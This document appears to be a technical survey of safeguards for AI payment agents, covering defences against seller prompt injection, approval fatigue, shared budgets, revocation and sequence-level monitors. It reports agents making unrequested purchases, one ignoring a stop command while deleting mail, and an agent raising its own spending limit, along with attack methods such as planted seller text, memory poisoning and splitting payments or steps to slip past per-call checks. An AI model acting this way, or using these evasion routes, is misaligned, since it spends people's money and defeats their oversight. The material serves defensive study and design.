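Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection), whose main checks compare what the agent does with what the user authorised and what the store displayed. A-VIP also scans the seller's text for malicious content, but only as a backup. Relying on this scanner would be risky, because attackers who used language models to reword their text got 79% of Branded Whisper commands past it.

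A-VIP blocks Vault Whisper by removing the email address from the card lookup call. The agent sends its current session number instead, and the wallet uses that to identify the customer, so a planted command can't make the agent look up someone else. The wallet then returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant, and expires after a short time.

For the cart, the agent's software saves the product number, price and currency of everything the store displays. A-VIP then accepts the signed cart only if every line matches a displayed product at its displayed price, the quantity is no more than the user asked for, and the total equals the sum of the lines. The payee must also be the merchant that displayed the product. A gift card that the store never displayed fails these checks even if the total stays under $120. The checks rejected every type of altered cart in the study, so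 they block Branded Whisper too.

The researchers report no false alarms from these checks, but their only evidence is 68 carts that matched their listings and the argument that arithmetic checks don't raise false alarms. Real shops are less consistent about when they show charges. A-VIP accepts shipping and tax if the store displayed them or the user authorised them, so it could reject an honest order from a store that first shows its delivery charge at checkout.

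Selection Whisper passes all these checks. Those 68 carts came from successful Selection attacks, and A-VIP was right to find nothing wrong with them. The store had displayed the $104 cartridge at $104, and no field in the cart or the mandate contradicts the false claim that the maker no longer sells the $60 model.

The only clue left is the price, so A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent chooses a more expensive product than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule would have triggered a confirmation for all 68 carts. It also triggered one for all 16 honest requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had set no budget. A seller can avoid the confirmation by matching the cheapest price, or by bundling an accessory with the product under a single product number.

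A-VIP doesn't ask for confirmation when the user has stated a budget, because it treats the budget as permission to spend up to that amount. This avoided every needless confirmation in the eight honest requests that included a budget. Louck and colleagues write that a budget avoids these confirmations without reducing coverage, but that doesn't follow from their rule. The toner firm has set a limit of $120, so A-VIP would let its agent buy the $104 cartridge without asking.

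## When should an agent ask again, and how is its authority passed on or withdrawn?

A-VIP could be changed to ask for confirmation even when the user has set a budget, but that would help only if the office manager reads the questions. Signed limits can also fail when two payments draw on one budget, when the agent hands the job to other agents, or when the manager changes their mind.

### Do people read approval prompts?

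An agent can ask before every purchase, before purchases above a certain amount, or only when something departs from the request. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet ask every time. The drawback is that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

The largest measurements of how people answer permission prompts come from coding, not shopping. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17%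 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing prompts with the check. The testers were not risking their own code, so people spending their own money may do better than the testers' 13.6%, but they could still tire in the same way.

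*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a test closer to shopping, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 travel insurance. One group was asked to approve every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, one of which was spending money.

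| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, and they approved 46%. So even software that detects every departure from a request may stop only about half of them if a person makes the final decision. With groups this small, the difference between the first two columns could easily be due to chance.

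The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because its members rarely settled anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, and then approved most of the agent's requests. Yan can't say why they approved more than the other groups did. The members felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

No real money was at stake, and some participants may have liked the idea of a lounge pass. The prompts also described each action neutrally, without pointing out that nobody had requested it. A prompt that said "You didn't ask for this" might work better, but Yan didn't test one.

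None of these studies tested a spending threshold, but Forter's order data give a rough idea of how often one would trigger. A $1,000 threshold would stop only 4% of agent orders for approval, while a $50 threshold would stop at least half. Being asked that often would soon tire people, and the $50 threshold would still let the lounge pass and the insurance through. An agent can also get around a threshold by splitting one order into two smaller ones, which is known as structuring.

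It seems best to refuse anything outside the signed limits and to ask only about departures within them. *Mandato* (2026) proposes signed mandates on agents' actions and takes a similar approach. Its software permits a tool call, refers it to a person or refuses it, and it refuses any call that no mandate covers.

The few remaining prompts should show what will happen in terms the user understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people probably also read an occasional question about the whole task more carefully.

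This arrangement can't catch a departure that the software doesn't recognise, such as a purchase based on a seller's false claim.

### Two $80 payments from a $100 budget

Suppose the firm gives its agent $100 for supplies. The agent buys toner for $80 at Inkwell and paper for $80 at another store at the same moment. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they cost $160.

Suppose an agent makes two $80 payments at different stores, one for toner and one for paper. If the mandate only sets a maximum of $100 per payment, both are valid. If $100 is the total budget, the wallet provider must add each new payment to the earlier ones. If it approves and records the toner payment before checking the paper, it gets a total of $160 and refuses the second payment. If it checks both payments before recording either, both go through. Both also go through if the mandate allows payment methods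 from two different wallets, the agent uses one for each payment, and each wallet counts only its own payments. The stores can't detect the overspending because neither sees the other's cart.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents which each check only their own spending can't protect a shared budget. Adding more such checks doesn't help, since none of them includes the total. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran a budget, tested this with three sub-agents working in parallel under a cap of 60 units. Each saw that nothing had been spent and went ahead, and the total came to 69. This happened in all 30 runs, but never when the software let only one agent check at a time and set the money aside in advance.

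AP2's rule against overlapping mandates should prevent this, because the agent may not sign for the paper unless it gets a receipt rejecting the toner payment. But AP2 relies mainly on the language model to apply that rule. The ordinary code that signs mandates can apply it much more safely, because a planted instruction can't make the code skip it. If several copies of the agent run at once, they must all use the same code to sign.

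A more reliable method is to reserve the money. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the check and the reservation must happen in one step. When the wallet approves the toner, it sets aside $80, which leaves $20, so the payment for the paper fails. *APEX* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, also adds up the day's spending in one place. But it counts only payments that have settled or whose tokens have been used, so two simultaneous requests might still both pass unless it handles them one at a time.

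The firm could instead split the budget in advance, with $50 for each store. Nobody then has to track the combined spending, but neither $80 order can go through, even though the firm has enough money for one of them.

If the wallet gets no reply from Inkwell, it has to decide whether to release the $80 it reserved. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that waiting longer never settles this, because a failed payment looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. The safe course is to hold the $80 until the store or its processor confirms what happened, though this may block a legitimate purchase in the meantime.

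A user who signs a $100 budget can't yet assume that anyone is tracking spending against it. According to FARIGATE's documentation, its gateway records AP2's budget and repeat-use limits but doesn't enforce them yet. For now, the simplest protection is to tie each budget to one payment method at one wallet that enforces the budget.

### Handing the job to other agents

An agent may give parts of a task to sub-agents. Suppose the firm's agent is allowed to buy one cartridge, and it sends two sub-agents to different stores, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the firm gets two cartridges. Zhou and Zhang use a similar case to show that limits on each sub-agent don't enforce a limit on the whole task.

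AP2's current specification does not cover passing mandates between agents. An open mandate names one agent's key, and a sub-agent that borrowed that key would have all the main agent's authority. It is safer for the sub-agent to send its cart back for the main agent's code to sign, which also keeps the counting in one place.

Other systems give each sub-agent a token that allows less than the main agent's own:

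- OAuth is a standard that lets software into an online account without the user's password. In an OAuth token exchange, the main agent presents its token to an authorisation server and asks for a narrower one, say for Inkwell only and for ten minutes. The server can record who is acting for whom. It must be online, and its own rules determine how narrow the new token is.
- A macaroon is a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer.
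- In a capability chain, each agent signs a statement that passes part of its authority to the next agent's key. The store or wallet checks every signature and confirms that no link allows more than the one before. An open mandate followed by a closed one is a short chain of this kind.

Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a fingerprint that depends on both a secret and the text. The issuer uses its secret key *k* to compute *s₀* = H(*k*, token number). To restrict the token to Inkwell, the main agent computes *s₁* = H(*s₀*, "only Inkwell") and passes on *s₁* but not *s₀*. The sub-agent can add "at most $60" in the same way. It can't remove "only Inkwell", because that would require *s₀*, which nobody can work out from *s₁*. The issuer knows *k*, so it can recompute the series and compare the final hash with the one it receives.

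If the services check them properly, macaroons and capability chains guarantee that no sub-agent can widen its own authority. They don't enforce a shared spending limit. A main agent with $100 can give two sub-agents a token for $80 each. Both tokens are narrower than the main agent's authority, but together they allow $160 of spending, so the budget still has to be reserved or split.

Tokens also can't enforce a restriction they don't contain. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The software turns this into a general permission to send mail, so the mail service correctly accepts a message to someone else. In a shopping example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks for a shirt under $30 and adds "do not buy it", but the agent still has a valid token from weeks earlier that permits checkout.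 The store accepts the token and sells the shirt. Operator's unrequested purchase of eggs was a similar failure.

### What the user can still stop

Suppose the manager signs an open mandate at 9:00 that expires at 10:00, then learns at 9:20 that a colleague has already bought toner. How much the manager can still stop depends on how far the purchase has gone.

| State at 9:20 | What can still stop it | What may go wrong |
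|---|---|---|
| The agent is still searching | The agent deletes the mandate | A sub-agent or a second copy of the agent carries on |
| The agent has signed, but the wallet hasn't released a payment token | The wallet refuses | AP2 sets out no way for the user to tell the wallet |
| The wallet has released the token, but the store hasn't charged it | The wallet or network cancels the token | AP2 doesn't require them to do so at the user's request |
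| The store hasn't replied | The agent doesn't try again | The first attempt may have succeeded |
| The store has taken the payment | Nothing; the firm needs a refund or a chargeback | A stablecoin payment has no chargeback |

AP2's documentation recommends, but doesn't require, that agents let users manage their active mandates. It describes no procedure for revoking a mandate, and AP2 relies largely on short expiry times. A faulty agent may not stop when asked. Yan cites an AI safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox and kept going after she told it to stop. The manager would do better to block the card at the wallet, although that also stops every other payment from the card.

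Successfully cancelling a task, closing the agent's program and revoking its token may still not stop a queued job, according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026). AP2 lets a payment mandate specify a later payment date, so a processor could be holding such a job. In Zhu and Wang's tests, which involved no real companies, a scheduled action still went through after a cancellation, and also when only the issuer had withdrawn the authority. It stopped when the service responsible for carrying it out had its own block.

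A revocation also takes time to spread. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing one agent's authority without disrupting others, estimates how many actions an agent can still take after its authority is revoked. It multiplies the agent's rate of actions by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the delay before the revocation arrives. An agent that makes a one-cent payment every two seconds, with a one-hour credential and a one-minute delay, could make 0.5 × 3,660 = 1,830 payments, or $18.30 in total. A five-minute credential would reduce the total to $1.80.

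*Mandato* has the user sign each revocation and sends it to every checkpoint that verifies mandates. A checkpoint whose list of revocations is too old refuses all requests. This seems the strongest design for payments, though a fault in distributing the list would block legitimate purchases too.

Revoking an agent's authority may not end the principal's legal obligations either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that at common law, a principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains bound to a seller who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. According to Fortune, the bill covers agents whose authority is limited and revocable, and directs the national standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that authority.

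### Turning a vague request into limits

All of these controls need limits that a program can check, but people often make requests such as "a good hotel, not too expensive", and AP2 has no standard limit for "good".

The agent therefore has to set numerical limits. A maximum of $200 a night would allow a noisy $199 room beside a motorway but reject a quiet $205 room with breakfast. A developer could define a new limit for guest ratings, but someone would have to decide whose ratings count, and the check would fail at any hotel that didn't recognise the new limit.

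AP2 lets the agent's developer decide how to draft a mandate. A user asked to approve the draft should notice a plain misunderstanding, such as the wrong city. They are less likely to notice a badly chosen limit, because few people know in advance whether $200 is right for a city they've never visited.

People's stated rules are also a weak guide to what they later accept. Before Yan's simulated day began, participants said what they would want the agent to do in certain cases. Some of them were later asked about 56 unrequested actions of a kind they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. A mandate that recorded their first answers exactly would have blocked those 24. It is hard to say whether the first answer or the second was the mistake.

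For a vague request, the safest approach is to delay giving the agent authority to pay. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting an agent explore first and ask for wider permission once it knows what it needs. The agent could search for hotels with no means of payment, then return with three rooms and their full prices. The user picks one and signs a closed mandate for that room, so the mandate doesn't have to express "good" as a number. But the user has to be available to choose, and the agent's selection of rooms still depends on the hotels' own descriptions.

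## Why watch sequences of tool calls and not single messages?

Two $80 payments exceed a $100 budget even though each is within it, so checking either payment alone won't reveal the problem. Many safeguards check one item at a time. An injection filter scans one tool result, a wallet compares one payment with a limit, and an approval screen shows one cart. A behavioural monitor is software that checks an agent's whole trace instead.

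### What a check on single calls can't express

A trace is a sequence a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, where each a is one tool call. Suppose a check passes or fails each call on its own, with no memory of earlier ones. The agent may continue as long as every call passes.

A check that examines each call separately can't distinguish one payment from three. If a $1,900 payment passes once, it passes three times, because the check has the same input each time. More generally, if calls a and b both pass, so does every sequence made from them, such as ab, ba or aab. If a rule allows a call in one sequence but forbids it in another, the check must either let the bad sequences through or block the good ones too.

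At least five kinds of rule can have this property:

| Subject of the rule | Calls that each pass | How the trace breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Buy toner for $80; buy paper for $80 | The budget for both is $100 |
| Order | Pay an invoice; get the manager's approval | The approval had to come first |
| Frequency | Buy data for one cent, every two seconds | The agent is stuck in a loop |
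| Data flow | Read the firm's $120 limit; offer a seller $120 | The seller learns the most the firm will pay |
| The user's request | Open one listing; buy that cartridge | The manager wanted the cheaper of two, and the agent never opened the other listing |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) writes each rule as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that gives the probability that a proposed call would break the rule. The inputs are the agent's identity (A), its trace so far (P), the proposed call (s), and a record shared by all of an organisation's agents (Σ). Ordinary access control, a fixed list of what each agent may do, is the special case that doesn't use P or Σ. The shared record matters if, for example, an agent is about to order toner that a colleague's agent has already bought. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't fit the formula, because it makes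 a breach less likely but can't stop one.

Checking calls in pairs isn't enough either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three tools: one may run on network A or B, another on B or C, and the third on A or C. Any two of the tools share a network, but there is no network on which all three may run.

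### Three payments of $1,900

Suppose the firm lets its agent pay up to $2,000 at a time. Within an hour, the agent sends three payments of $1,900 to a payee the firm has never dealt with. Each is under the limit, but together they come to $5,700. This is structuring, and it can happen without an attacker. An agent might split a $5,700 bill because its payment tool rejected the full amount. Zhang and colleagues warn that valid blockchain payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing.

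A limit of $2,000 per payee per day would stop the second payment, because the total would reach $3,800. But it also matters when the counter resets. Suppose the daily limit is $4,000 and the agent pays $1,900 at 23:40, 23:55 and 00:10. A counter that resets at midnight records $3,800 on one day and $1,900 on the next, so all three payments pass. A counter that covers the last 24 hours reaches $5,700 and blocks the third.

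*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, uses such rolling totals by day, week and month, and a maximum for each payment. It can also require a review of the first payment under a new permission. The manager might notice the unfamiliar payee in that review, but if they approve the first $1,900 payment, only the totals can stop the other two.

The same three payments could be legitimate, for instance if a new supplier delivered three printers and invoiced each separately. The trace shows the payments but not the reason for them, so it is better to hold the next payment and ask than to treat the pattern as proof of fraud.

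An agent might change its spending limit before it pays. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a test in which an agent is asked to pay out 600 yuan under a daily limit of 500 and has a tool for changing the limit. If the agent raises the limit to 600 and then pays, the payment is within the new limit, so the problem is visible only in the earlier call.

### A changed bank account and a normal invoice

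Suppose the firm now pays Inkwell by bank transfer, and its agent may edit the record of suppliers' account numbers. A thief's false notice of new bank details, described earlier, then takes four calls to succeed:

1. The agent reads an email, apparently from Inkwell, saying that the store has changed banks.
2. It replaces the account number in Inkwell's record.
3. Two weeks later, it opens a genuine Inkwell invoice for $115.
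4. It pays $115 to the account in the record.

Each call looks reasonable on its own. Suppliers do change banks, the invoice is real, the amount is normal and the payee is a supplier the firm knows. But the thief receives the $115. Checking total spending wouldn't reveal the theft, because the firm has spent exactly what it owed. The error was using an account number from an unverified email in a payment without anyone confirming it.

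A monitor could block payments to any changed account until a person has phoned the supplier to confirm it. It would need to store only whether each supplier's current account number is confirmed, but it would have to keep that record for weeks. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that persist between sessions, includes a similar case. False text on a product page led an agent running on a Qwen3 model to save a new payee in its long-term notes for future orders. The attack succeeded, and the agent still got full marks for the user's task. A monitor that starts a new trace with every session would have no record of where the payee came from.

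A check on one call could also prevent the loss in the Inkwell example. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, describes a hidden instruction in an invoice that makes a finance assistant swap a supplier's account number. It suggests requiring human confirmation for bank details. If the firm applied that rule to every change, it would stop the second call without using the call history. Suppliers rarely change banks, so this would add little work. The history becomes useful when people or other software can also edit the record, or when the firm wants to confirm only numbers that came from an email.

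### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what software can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a breach. A rule has to meet three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put that right.
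- Every breach shows within a finite number of steps. If a run σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, its first i steps already break it.

Rules of this kind are called safety properties because they require that some bad thing never happens. Examples are "never pay an unconfirmed account" and "never spend more than $2,000 a day", which an agent breaks with the payment that takes the day's total over the limit. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for that rule needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

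The rule "Inkwell must eventually deliver the toner" fails the third condition. However long the firm waits, the parcel could still arrive later, so no finite trace proves a breach. Schneider discusses a similar rule for online sales. Once a seller has been paid, a monitor can stop it from doing anything except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller serve them.

A rule about data flow fails the first condition. If the agent offers a seller $120, it may have revealed the firm's limit, or it may have picked a round number that happens to match. Whether it revealed the limit depends on what it would have offered under a different one, and a single trace can't show that. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as "send no messages to sellers after reading the limit", which also blocks harmless messages.

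Strict rules of this kind can block many combinations of tools. Chris Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft combined the security policies of 32 tools. In the default mode, a tool can't join a session that handles data above its clearance, which ruled out 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets such tools take part but keeps sensitive data inside the organisation, still ruled out 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures count possible combinations, not the ones people use, so the effect on real work could be much smaller or larger.

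Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. If the firm's agent can pay through a browser as well as through its payment tool, a rule that covers only the payment tool won't stop browser payments.

### Before or after the money moves

Even when a breach shows in the trace, the monitor may be unable to stop it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. A monitor can enforce a waiting period after a failed login by blocking the next login, but it can't guarantee that a store answers every request within three minutes, because it can't stop time from passing.

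A monitor placed in front of the payment tool can block the agent's call, but once the money has been sent, it can usually only observe the transfer. If the monitor recognises the pattern in the three $1,900 payments before the second, the firm has paid $1,900. If it recognises the pattern before the third, the firm has paid $3,800, and if it reads the logs overnight, the firm has paid all $5,700.

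The firm can dispute card payments the next day but not stablecoin payments, so for stablecoin payments the timing of detection is decisive. But an early decision rests on less evidence, since a single $1,900 payment to a new payee looks like any first purchase from a supplier. A written limit avoids this problem because software can check whether the proposed payment would push the total over the limit before allowing the call. A monitor that looks for suspicious patterns must either wait for more payments or block more honest ones.

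### Experiments with harmless-looking calls

Several experiments suggest that combinations of calls are a common weak point in agents. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 popular open-source agent applications, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The software was built to look for such combinations, so the share may be lower among vulnerabilities in general.

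*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice when a series of harmless calls adds up to harm. In one example, an agent compresses a document into an archive, deletes the original as a duplicate and then deletes all old archives, which destroys the only copy. Each of the 483 cases has two to six calls, and every call except the last is harmless by itself. The settings include banking, travel and office work.

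The attacker had up to three attempts to get the last call made. Averaged over eight agents, the attack succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first attempt and 91.2% by the third. The final success rate was above 90% for seven of the agents, including those running on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1. It was 77.8% for Magistral Small, partly because that agent sometimes couldn't carry out the task.

The earlier calls explain only part of this success. On 390 of the cases, a single request for the last step succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The researchers also wrote the earlier conversation themselves instead of running each agent through it. On real file and browser tools, where the attacker knew less about the setting, the success rate for GPT-4.1 was 35.5%, and 12.5% when the attacker improvised without a prepared chain.

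The team then added defences to the instructions of the GPT-4.1 agent:

| Defence | Success on first attempt | Success by third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| Warn the agent about ten common failures | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
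| Add guidelines learned from earlier attacks | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The instruction to weigh harms and benefits told the agent to consider the whole conversation. It helped at first, but the attacker overcame most of that protection within two more attempts. So access to the full sequence isn't enough if the model doesn't recognise what the steps do together. Li and colleagues didn't test a separate behavioural monitor, so their results show how agents fail but not that a monitor would do better.

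*AgentLAB*, the benchmark whose shopping test led agents to overpay, has 644 cases in 28 simulated settings. One of its five attack types also combines harmless-looking tool calls to cause harm. The table shows this attack type's success rates with no defence, with a safety reminder in the agent's instructions, and with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard |
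|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Direct persuasion worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27.2% of cases, so its resistance to a plainly harmful request didn't carry over to one broken into steps. The Llama Guard results weaken the case against checking single messages, because this text classifier cut the success of the stepwise attacks by about half for several models, even though each step was supposed to look harmless. It barely helped against direct persuasion, where one would expect it to do better. Some of the attacker's messages may have looked more harmful than intended. Even with Llama Guard, the attacks still succeeded in nearly half of cases or more.

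In both experiments, the attacker writes the user's own messages. That fits a dishonest customer or someone using a stolen account better than a seller, who can only plant text in what the agent reads. *AgentLAB* tested planted text separately. When the attacker spread the text over several steps instead of planting one command, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 21.5% against GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% against GPT-4o. Neither version ever succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

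Software can check a written rule more reliably than the model can. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on customer-service tasks with rules such as "confirm who the customer is before opening an order". Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. Both reached 100% when software compared each proposed call with the trace and made the model try again after a violation, which follows from the design because the software lets no violating call through. The agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, with Claude rising from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%.

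### Would something simpler do?

A running total would be enough to stop the three payments, but it is already a record of the sequence, because its value depends on earlier calls. Kaptein and colleagues point out that most rules don't need the full trace, only a few values updated after each call, such as the number of steps so far or whether anyone has given approval. AP2's total budgets and limits on repeat use rely on such values.

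But someone has to choose those values in advance, and a dollar total doesn't show where Inkwell's account number came from. Counters can also interact in unexpected ways. Suppose the agent has one single-use permission to order paper and another to order toner, and its software uses the first permission that fits. The manager then widens the paper permission to "paper or toner". If the agent orders toner first, it uses up the widened permission, so the paper order fails, but the agent can order toner a second time.

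*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents software that looks for this kind of mistake. In a test with 51 permission changes, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke at least one. The paper's monitor also treats a permission as used even if the call fails. For payments, this guards against paying twice if the reply to the first payment is lost, but it can use up the permission before the toner is ordered.

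Another objection is that one call often contains all the evidence. If Inkwell charges $140 against a $120 limit, or a planted command sends the money to an unlisted store, a monitor can detect the problem without seeing earlier calls. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment permissions, includes a policy that allows up to $2,500 per payment to three named recipients, and software can apply it to each call separately. Such a check is simple and needs no stored history, so it works on the first payment. Of the vulnerabilities that Wu and colleagues confirmed, 63 needed only one tool. A firm should therefore keep its single-call checks and add sequence rules for what they miss.

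The hardest objection is that some frauds leave an ordinary sequence of calls. When Inkwell falsely states that the $60 cartridge is no longer on sale, the agent searches, opens the listings, fills the cart and pays $115, just as it would if the statement were true. The names and order of the calls are therefore weak evidence of fraud here. The results in the trace include the false statement but nothing that shows it is false.

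A monitor can also apply a correct rule to false information. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker has altered the directory a monitor relies on for addresses, the monitor will approve the wrong address. A monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the firm never asked for a cartridge that fits its printer, the order for one that does not fit breaks no rule.

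## How does a monitor of tool calls work, and who is placed to run one?

A monitor can compare an agent's actions with its past behaviour, so it doesn't need a written rule for everything. Suppose the toner firm's agent has paid 400 invoices, and each time it opened the invoice, found the matching order, looked up the supplier and then paid. A payment made without finding the order would stand out, even if no written rule required that step. Some monitors use a written policy and others use a record of past behaviour, but the steps before and after the comparison are much the same.

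### From a tool call to a decision

For the firm's invoice agent, a monitor would work roughly like this:

1. A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, receives the payment call before the payment tool does.
2. The gateway attaches the call to a particular agent and session.
3. It turns the call and the ones before it into features, such as the tool's name, the amount, whether the payee is new and how long ago the last call was.
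4. It scores those features against a policy or a baseline, which is a description of the agent's normal behaviour.
5. It lets the call through, logs it for later, holds it, asks the user or blocks it.

The gateway has to keep its own records because MCP doesn't require anyone to log tool calls, as *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) points out. MCP also gives the agent's software no built-in warning when a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. A gateway can catch such a change by saving a hash of each description and checking the current description against it at every session.

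A monitor needs to attach each call to the right agent because normal behaviour differs so much between agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a separate baseline for each agent, with measurements that suit its job. A monitor might count outgoing emails for a support agent and commands run for a coding agent. If the firm's shopping agent and invoice agent share one login, their records blend into a baseline that fits neither. AP2's open mandates help tell agents apart, since each contains the public key of the agent allowed to use it.

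The last step determines how much trouble the monitor causes. Logging a call doesn't stop it, and asking too often tires people out. *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) compared several defences on 38 harmless tasks. Three of them sent every task to a person for review, and another sent two thirds. The paper's own defence sent none and still let 37 of the 38 tasks (97.4%) through. A monitor that refers everything to the user can look safe in a test simply because the user is making the decisions.

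A serious alarm may require stopping the agent altogether. AWS recommends saving the agent's memory and pending operations, then revoking its credentials, then notifying any other software that depends on the agent. Closing the program isn't enough, because someone can restart it with the same permissions.

### Learning the normal order of calls

An automaton is a map of states and of the calls that may follow each one. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, describes a firewall that builds this map from records of normal runs. Each state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it:

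sⱼ = (tⱼ, (tⱼ₋₃, tⱼ₋₂, tⱼ₋₁))

In the invoice agent's records, "pay" always follows "open invoice, find order, look up supplier". If a planted instruction makes the agent try to pay straight after opening the invoice, the gateway blocks the call because the map contains no such transition. The software also drops any state with fewer than three recorded onward steps, because so few examples are weak evidence of what is normal.

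The firewall also checks the call's arguments. A number must fall within the range of past values, widened by 5% at each end, so if past invoices ran from $40 to $400, the firewall accepts $38 to $420. It converts free text into a vector and measures the distance from the average of past texts. Some sensitive fields, such as file paths, must exactly match a value in the records.

Dang tested the firewall on customer service, operating-system automation and database administration, with 1,000 attempts per type of attack in each. The table shows average attack success rates.

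| Defence | All five attack types | Multi-step data theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| PromptArmor, which filters the text an agent receives | 32.9% | 75.0% |
| Aegis, which scans calls without tracking their order | 12.8% | 35.0% |
| Dang's firewall | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Dang's firewall and Aegis together | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The firewall took 2.2 milliseconds per call, too short to notice in a payment. It also broke 2.0% of harmless tasks. At that rate, about four legitimate payments would fail each month at a firm that pays 200 invoices a month. That may be tolerable if a person can release them the same day.

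Some of the protection did not depend on tracking the order of tool calls. In the customer-service test, 42% of the blocked data thefts used a tool that never appeared in the agent's normal records, so a simple list of allowed tools would also have stopped them. The other 58% used familiar tools at the wrong point in the sequence.

A firewall that tracks more earlier calls stops more attacks but also breaks more harmless tasks. In a test on 200 attacks that open with normal-looking calls, a firewall that tracked one earlier call stopped none of them, and one that tracked two let 45% through. With three, no attack succeeded. The share of harmless tasks broken rose to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five, because longer sequences have fewer past examples.

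Even three calls is little history for detecting payment fraud. In the earlier example of a supplier's changed bank details, the agent edits the account number two weeks before it pays the invoice. Dang's firewall starts afresh with each session, so on the day of the payment it would find the usual four calls in the usual order.

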